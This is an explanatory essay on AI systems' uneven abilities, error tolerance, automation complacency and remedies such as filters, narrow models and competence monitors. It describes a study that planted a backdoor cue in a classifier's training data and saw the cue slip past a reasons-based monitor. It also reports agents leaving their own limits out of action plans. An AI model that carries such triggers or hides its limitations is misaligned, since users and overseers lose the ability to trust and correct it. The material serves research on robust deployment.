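Gans gives each user a tolerance for error, *q*, which is small when mistakes do serious damage or are hard to check. Using the system on a task is worth 1 − (expected squared error)/*q*, where a perfect answer is worth 1 and doing without the system is worth 0. The results then depend only on *R* = 3*λq*, the user's tolerance divided by the mean error. A user who cannot see the gaps gains 1 − 1/*R* per task on average, so relying on the system is worthwhile only if *R* is above 1. A user who can see them does without the system on every task where it would do more harm than good.

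The table evaluates Gans's formulas at four values of *R*.

| *R* | Value per task, relying on every answer | Value per task, skipping bad gaps | Cost of not seeing the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

Going down the table, the system improves while its user keeps doing the same work. The loss from not seeing the gaps falls from 34% of a perfect answer's value to almost nothing as *R* rises from 1 to 4, and Gans proves that it always falls. So although unevenness survives scaling in this model, it matters less as the system improves, and the model by itself gives no reason to think that hidden boundaries get worse.

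(In the top row, a sensible user who could not see the gaps would simply refuse the system and get zero. Seeing them is then worth 0.18 per task, less than in the second row. A map of the gaps is most valuable to someone who is just on the edge of using the system at all.)

The result changes if the user's work changes. Suppose a company starts at *R* = 2, then buys a system with four times as many known points and uses it for contracts instead of newsletters. If the company tolerates only one-eighth as much error in contracts, *R* falls to 1. The new system is better at every task, but the loss from not seeing its gaps is about six and a half times as large as before.

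Users could also learn where the gaps are. Gans treats this as mapping an unknown landscape from noisy measurements, and finds that the speed of learning depends on how much users can infer about similar tasks from one observation. A company that feeds the same form into the same template can learn quickly, but someone who uses a chatbot for many different tasks learns slowly because one success or failure is a poor guide to the next task.

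Limits can also be hard to find because the system has improved. Cautious users stop giving it tasks on which it has failed, so they never find out when a new version can do them. A firm that gave up on automatic Danish translation in 2023 may still be paying for a translator it doesn't need.

### The argument that limits become harder to find

Gans's result holds the user's behaviour fixed. A more pessimistic argument says that behaviour will change as systems improve:

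1. With more training, failures become rarer and follow less of a pattern.
2. People learn a system's limits from the failures they see.
3. People check less carefully when failures are rare.
4. As people come to trust a system, they give it work in which mistakes cost more.
5. Therefore the remaining limits become harder to find and do more harm.

Finding a limit and suffering harm from it need separate treatment, because a limit could become harder to find while causing less damage.

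Rarer failures take longer to find. If a system fails at random on a fraction *f* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tasks is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of tasks a user needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Tasks needed | At ten tasks per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | 6 weeks |
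| 0.1% | 2,995 | more than a year |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because users can miss failures. If users notice 80% of failures when the failure rate is 10%, but only 30% when it is 1%, the number of tasks needed rises from 36 to 998. One failure also doesn't establish a pattern, and a person who wants five examples before drawing a conclusion will wait five times as long on average.

The claim that failures lose their pattern has much less support. Errors in Humanity's First Exam cluster together, and the stronger models in *GENSTRAT* were less erratic. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) took 8,573 wrong answers that 24 models gave to questions about images and sorted them into 11 causes. When at least five models failed on the same question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. If failures were random, models from different companies would not fail for the same reason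 so often.

A pattern of failures is useful to users only if they can apply it before they know the answer. Anyone could follow a rule such as "Don't trust it to count things in photographs." But the largest single cause of failure in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, at 21%, was missing the decisive visual clue, and users can't apply that as a rule unless they have already spotted the clue themselves.

### Learning from other people's failures

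People do learn from failures they see, and in the survey by Vafa and colleagues a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change someone's expectations. People can also learn from failures that others see. If a thousand people each give a model ten tasks a day, they will see about 100 failures a day, even if the model fails only 1% of the time. If they share what they find, a limit that would take one person six weeks to run into could be widely known by the evening. Kelly and colleagues could use social media as the starting point for their exam because users had already shared so many elementary mistakes there.

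People are more likely to share failures that are funny and quick to verify, though, such as a model being unable to count mugs. If a model gets the notice period wrong in one lease out of 200, the mistake is not funny or quick to verify, and most of the people affected won't know about it. Pooled experience probably works well for limits that are absurd and visible, and poorly for dull errors in specialist work.

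Famous failures and successes may both mislead people about ordinary cases. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model's strongest abilities may overestimate its weakest ones and trust it too much.

### Complacency and rare targets

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched for engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the person was supposed to catch it. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group caught far fewer of the missed faults than people in the other group. When watching the engine was their only job, they caught nearly all of them.

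So the participants were able to see the failures, but they had other things to do, and the machine's steady performance gave them little reason to look. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Most people who use AI at work also have other tasks to attend to, which is usually why they wanted help.

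People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for knives in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Some of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. A clerk who approves an AI system's work may not be able to take back an approval after moving on to the next item.

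Both lines of research support the premise that people check less well when failures are rare, but not the conclusion that more failures get through. If half of 1,000 pictures contain a tool, missing 7% of the tools means missing 35. If only 1% of the pictures contain a tool, missing 30% means missing 3. The miss rate rose about fourfold, but the number of missed tools still fell by more than 90%.

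The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose better training cuts a model's failure rate from 10% to 1%, and its users relax so much that they catch 30% of failures instead of 80%.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Share that users catch | 80% | 30% |
| Failures that get through | 20 | 7 |

Even if the users stopped checking altogether, only 10 failures would get through, half as many as before. When failures become ten times rarer, more can get through only if the share that users miss grows more than tenfold. That can't happen with users who already missed 20%, but it can with very careful ones. Proofreaders who caught 95% of the old model's failures let 5 through per 1,000 tasks. If they relax and catch only 30% of the new model's failures, they will let 7 through. A law firm or hospital pharmacy that checks everything twice therefore has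 more to lose from complacency than an office that never checked much.

Better training, meanwhile, does not change the hiddenness score, because users who cannot tell good tasks from bad ones score 50 whether they expect 90% success or 99%. It does mean that users cross the boundary less often and are more surprised when they do.

### Higher stakes

The argument about harm therefore depends mostly on the claim that users move to work with higher stakes. In the example, the total harm from undetected failures stays the same if each one costs 20/7, or about 2.9, times as much as before. If a mistake in a newsletter costs £100 to put right, the old model's 20 undetected failures cost £2,000. If the company also gives the new model its invoices, and the average mistake now costs £300, the remaining 7 failures cost £2,100. The total would also be £2,100 if the company used the new model only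 for newsletters but gave it three times as many tasks.

Users plausibly do give better models higher-stakes work. Companies buy these models partly to automate work they would not have trusted to the old ones, and a typical mistake does more harm when agents act without waiting for approval. But higher-stakes work is also worth more when it succeeds, as invoices are worth more than newsletters, so greater harm from mistakes need not mean that raising the stakes was a bad decision. The danger is greatest when users raise the stakes because a system did well on easier work, since 1,000 successful newsletters are very weak evidence about invoices when abilities are uneven.

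## How remedies can trade one kind of brittleness for another

A company that uses a model for its newsletters may want to use it for invoices too. It could widen the model's scope by training it on more invoices or connecting it to the accounts database. It could make the boundary less abrupt by having a clerk take over as soon as an invoice gets complicated. It could also make the boundary visible by giving staff a list of the invoices the model cannot read. But staff would still not know which invoices the model gets wrong after the extra training, and the list would not help the model read any more of them.

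A remedy for one kind of brittleness can worsen another. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, cites work by Carlson and Doyle on systems that are "robust to perturbations they were designed to handle" but fragile to unexpected ones. *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex* (2018) calls it a fundamental property of all feedback systems that features protecting against some disturbances necessarily create hidden fragility to others. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish how much fragility a remedy adds. For the clerks who used Ninety-five, a list of five names saved 500 hours of checking a month without obviously making anything else worse.

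### Compensation and early handover

The hypothetical ship's autopilot reached its rudder limit at 40 knots of wind. Suppose the owners fit a larger rudder, so that each degree corrects for 3 knots instead of 2. The autopilot can now hold its course in winds of up to 60 knots, so its scope is wider. But the compass also looks normal up to that speed. If the crew then has to take over, the sea will be rougher than before, and they will have had less practice at steering in strong winds.

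*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes a similar problem in aircraft. It summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that when one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour, it could take the aircraft into unusual states that crews found harder to recover from. The sample includes only flights on which something went wrong, so we can't tell from it how often compensation prevented trouble.

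Designers can keep the compensation and display how much of it is left. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, use a measure that Woods and other researchers call capacity for maneuver. For a single control, it is:

reserve = 1 − (size of the current control input ÷ largest possible input)

With the original rudder, the ship has 75% of its reserve left at 10 knots of wind and 5% left at 38 knots, but the compass reads the same at both. An alarm set to sound when the reserve falls to 25% would go off at 30 knots.

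Eraslan and colleagues tested the timing of such an alarm with 15 people, one of them a pilot, in a flight simulation where the controls suddenly lost much of their effect. The alarm signaled each person to take over from the autopilot immediately, 1.1 seconds, or 5.5 seconds after the fault. The researchers chose 1.1 seconds because a mathematical model predicted that a pilot watching the reserve would have noticed the fault by then.

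| Who flew after the fault | Tracking error | Rise in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | not reported |
| Person alerted after 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| Person alerted immediately | 354 | 82 |
| Person alerted after 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |

The late alarm was clearly worse than the other two. The reserve-based alarm gave the smoothest handover, but its advantage over the immediate alarm in tracking error could easily be due to chance. With a milder fault and only three participants, the reserve-based alarm did not make the handover smoother either. Participants only had to respond to a sound, which is easier than noticing a falling gauge while doing other work.

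The reserve can be misleading on its own. In the experiment, the autopilot had the largest average reserve but the worst tracking error, because it did not use the controls enough to deal with the fault. A crew that watched only the reserve would have thought the autopilot was coping well.

Early handover also narrows the autopilot's scope. Suppose the ship meets winds of 30 to 40 knots on 50 days a year and stronger winds on another two. If the crew takes over whenever the 25% alarm sounds, they will steer by hand on 52 days instead of two. That keeps them in practice, but the autopilot does less of the work the owners bought it for.

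### Declared limits and fixed lists

Designers can also state a system's limits before anyone uses it. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) advises that, when setting a system's requirements, they find out where an AI component is brittle and map the limits of both the AI and the people working with it. The paper's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The designers relied on the safety driver to step in at the system's boundary, but they had chosen not to alert the driver when the vision system had trouble identifying a possible threat. The car also could not detect that the driver was distracted.

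A declared limit can be a notice to users or a filter that enforces the limit. Suppose a bank's chatbot, built on a general-purpose model, answers 900 of every 1,000 customer questions correctly. The bank then adds a filter that refuses any question outside 20 listed topics.

| Per 1,000 questions | On the list | Off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 |
| Would get a right answer without the filter | 580 | 320 |
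| Would get a wrong answer without the filter | 20 | 80 |

The filter makes the boundary abrupt. A customer who has lost a card gets full instructions, while one who has lost a card abroad may get nothing. But the boundary is now visible, because a customer who gets no answer knows at once to phone the bank. The filter blocks 80 wrong answers and 320 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. It also lets through 20 wrong answers on the approved topics, which customers may now be less likely to doubt.

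The bank could instead tell the model itself to stay on topic. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether general models given a specific purpose accept requests that fit it and refuse those that don't, and found that even the strongest were far from reliable. Adding reminders to the prompt substantially improved their refusals. The models tested are now more than a year old, but a bank that relied on instructions alone would still need to test whether its model follows them, because a stated limit that the model doesn't follow gives users false confidence.

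### Deliberately narrow models

Another option is to build a model that can do only one job. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, take the word "monotropic" from a theory of autism in which a person's attention concentrates on a few interests. Their argument for such models runs roughly as follows:

1. The expected harm from a model's mistakes is the sum, over all subjects, of the chance of a question on that subject, the error rate there and the harm per error.
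2. A broad model answers questions on subjects where its error rate is high, and its users cannot easily spot the wrong answers.
3. A narrow model trained on verified data makes almost no errors in its own subject and refuses questions on others.
4. Therefore a narrow model does less harm.

Their example is Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on 60,000 computer-generated problems about how loaded shafts bend and wear out, each with a calculated solution. On 6,000 further problems, all its answers passed automated checks of their structure and numbers. When they asked it about history, literature or general physics, it produced repetitive nonsense. Users would see immediately that something was wrong, even though the model did not refuse to answer as in step 3.

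However, a declared domain can differ from the real competence envelope. Mini-Enedina ended its answers correctly 85% of the time at the hardest of three levels, compared with 97% and 100% at the other two. The hardest problems and solutions can run to about 14,000 tokens, close to the model's maximum of 14,336. An engineer could not learn this from the description "shaft analysis". The test problems also came from the same generator as the training problems, so a shaft problem in an engineer's own words might fall outside the envelope.

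Questions just outside the domain are a bigger worry than questions about history. If someone described a flat plate using terms for shafts, the model might produce a neat calculation that did not apply. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that a domain's boundary is often fuzzy and that they have no formal way to define it. They also did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model given the same extra training, so it is unclear whether its narrow scope made it more accurate.

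The argument also covers only the harm from wrong answers. By that measure, a model that refused every question would be ideal. Users a narrow model can't help still have a problem to solve, and may take it to a less reliable source. The case for narrow models is therefore strongest when the job is easy to define, mistakes do serious harm, and users have another good source of help for everything else.

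*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent draws on a shared store of tested workflows instead of improvising a procedure for every request. Each workflow could be narrow while the store covered a wide range of requests, and many users would share the cost of engineering them. But the agent would still have to choose the right workflow. If it handled a disputed payment with the workflow for ordinary refunds, the result could be wrong even if every step ran correctly.

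### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, recommend keeping people in control of a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability, and then switching straight to full automation. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle. The name refers to the jump from human control to full automation, not to how quickly a machine's performance drops.

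The principle is a warning against partial automation, in which a machine does most of a task and a person waits to take over. Because people grow complacent about machines that seldom fail, a more reliable machine can make the handover worse if it still needs a person standing by. Young and Stanton make exceptions for parts of a task that take little conscious thought or that require faster reactions than people have, such as stability control in cars.

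Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts the speed. As an interim step, Young and Stanton suggest using its sensors to inform drivers instead, by showing them that distance or warning them when they are too close. The driver stays in control, so a failed sensor does not force a sudden handover. This design gives up some of the automation's scope to avoid an abrupt and possibly hidden boundary.

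This trade could result in more deaths. Young and Stanton cite estimates that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They see some merit in the estimates, but question whether they account for the problems people have when supervising automation. Perfect reliability is also a standard no human driver meets. A car that occasionally failed but never needed a passenger to take over would still avoid the handover problem.

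The principle is clearer when applied to the two office programs. Twenty follows it at the level of whole tasks, because it either completes a task or returns it untouched. Checking all of Ninety-five's work is the kind of supervision that Young and Stanton distrust, yet it took 550 hours a month, compared with 800 with Twenty. An office that followed the principle would choose Twenty and work the extra 250 hours a month to avoid the risk that clerks stop checking properly.

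### A live signal of distance from the envelope

A fixed list gives no warning when conditions change after it is written. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) proposes a signal that estimates during use how far a system is from the edge of its competence envelope, the set of conditions in which both its answers and its reasons for them stay reliable. The paper considers four kinds of stress: inputs that drift away from the training data, too little data, deliberate tampering, and failing or limited hardware.

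The monitor combines three measurements, none of which requires knowing the right answers:

- **Drift:** A second program tries to tell new inputs from old ones. If it can only guess, the inputs have probably not changed much.
- **Change in reasons:** The monitor compares the features that now influence the system's decisions with those that influenced them originally.
- **Uncertainty:** The monitor checks how poorly the system's predictions fit new cases, using earlier cases with known answers as a guide.

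Shakhovska and colleagues check a model's reasons as well as its answers because good answers can hide a fault. They prove that two models can give identical answers on all the test data even though one has learned to react to something absent from that data. To demonstrate the danger, they planted a rare cue in the training messages of a program that predicts which Telegram posts people will forward widely. The program's measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%, but an attacker who added the cue to other messages could fool it 88% of the time, up from 28%. The measure of changed reasons rose with the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the study's warning limit of 0.20.

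In the main tests, the researchers trained one program on Telegram posts from January 2026 and another on 2019 Reddit posts about climate. On later posts, error rates rose from 13% to 35% for the Telegram program and from 15% to 35% for the Reddit program. The monitor's readings had a rank correlation with the errors of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. These figures cover only a handful of months and years, and errors grew over time, so simply counting the time since training might have tracked the errors about as well.

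The monitor also helped choose which posts the program should decline to judge. The table converts the Telegram results into numbers per 1,000 posts.

| Posts answered | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 710 | 290 | 0 |
| 700 | 539 | 161 | 300 |
| 500 | 405 | 95 | 500 |

Declining the first 300 posts avoided 129 errors and lost 171 right answers, or about 1.3 right answers per error avoided. Declining the next 200 lost about two per error avoided. A more cautious setting therefore makes the remaining answers more reliable but narrows the scope, and it loses more right answers for each further error avoided. The best setting depends on how serious an error is.

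A system can fall back on something simpler instead of declining. Shakhovska and colleagues propose moving from a large model to a smaller one, then to a readable model and finally to fixed rules. They also tested a system that combined the text of Reddit posts with information about their authors and communities. When the text became unreliable, the error rate was 31% if the monitor set each source's weight, and 45% if the system relied on each source's own confidence, which stayed high for the damaged text. In another test, the only good source failed and no weighting could make up for it, so a fallback makes failure less abrupt only if the backup still works where the main system doesn't.

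This approach is hard to apply to open-ended tasks. A program that sorts posts does one job, so its owners can collect normal posts and measure how much new ones differ from them. A general-purpose model receives requests for poems, tax advice and computer code, and there is no obvious way to rank them all by how close they are to its limits. The model may easily write a wedding speech for two lighthouse keepers, which is an unusual request, but struggle to count the mugs in an ordinary photograph. When abilities are jagged in this way, the unfamiliarity of a request is a poor guide to whether the model will fail.

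Shakhovska and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only after adapting it to the same Telegram prediction task. The reasons measured for its predictions were unstable, and the check missed a planted trigger because the researchers ran it on messages that did not contain the trigger. A company that uses a large model for one repeated job, such as reading invoices, could still collect normal invoices and watch for drift away from them. For open-ended work, estimating the chance of success directly, perhaps from the model's internal activity, may be more promising than measuring how far an input is from normal examples.

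### People who stretch past the boundary

These remedies are all meant to move, mark or soften a boundary that designers can describe. Woods is more interested in what happens when events cross it anyway, and uses "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to keep working past its boundary by finding new resources, methods and priorities. FAA slides (2022) distinguish this from robustness, which means adjusting the competence envelope to handle disruptions that designers already understand well.

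After a coach crash, for example, an emergency department might call in off-duty nurses, treat people in a corridor and send those with minor injuries elsewhere. Having more beds makes a department more robust, while being able to reorganise like this in ten minutes gives it more graceful extensibility.

Woods calls catching such surprises "a fundamentally human capability", although technology can help. Managers can weaken this capability if they respond to every surprise by demanding stricter adherence to the plan, because staff then learn not to take the initiative and units become less willing to help one another. A fixed list that keeps a chatbot safe could do harm if the bank also made its staff stick to it. The 18 aviation events give Woods's view some support, since flight crews played a central part in resolving problems by changing which automated systems were in use.

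AI agents can do some of this stretching themselves. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 simulated healthcare jobs such as registering patients, and added technical, human and staffing problems in three stages. The agents changed the task or its priorities in 5 of the 120 action plans at the first stage and in 115 at the last. When one agent could not register a patient the usual way, it took the name by voice and stored it locally for a later handover.

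But the agents increasingly improvised by turning to people. The number of plans in which a person had to complete the core task rose from 0 to 54 and then to 88. The increase is partly a result of the design, because each stage deliberately left the agents with fewer options. The agents also only wrote plans, and the researchers recorded what each plan contained without judging whether it was appropriate. Still, the results suggest that an agent's ability to improvise may depend on having a person available to help.

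The agents did not always reveal their limits when they asked for help. At the last stage, 62 of the 120 internal assessments the researchers requested mentioned a limit on the agent's own abilities, but only 34 of the action plans did. A nurse who saw only the plan could know that the agent needed help but not why.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes measuring graceful extensibility in robots and similar agents as the greatest stress at which performance remains acceptable. This measure is useful, but it mainly locates the boundary. Two robots with the same limit would score the same even if, beyond it, one dropped its load and the other put it down and fetched a trolley. A test of Woods's idea would have to continue past the limit and record what the system, including its people, did next.

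Relying on people to take over when the program fails also requires keeping enough of them. Suppose the office knows which five types of task Ninety-five gets wrong and employs clerks for only the 50 hours a month that those tasks take. If a change in the law makes the program fail on another ten types, the clerks will have 150 hours of work a month. The office will need spare staff who can still do tasks that the program has handled for years, and paying them will use up some of the savings from the program.
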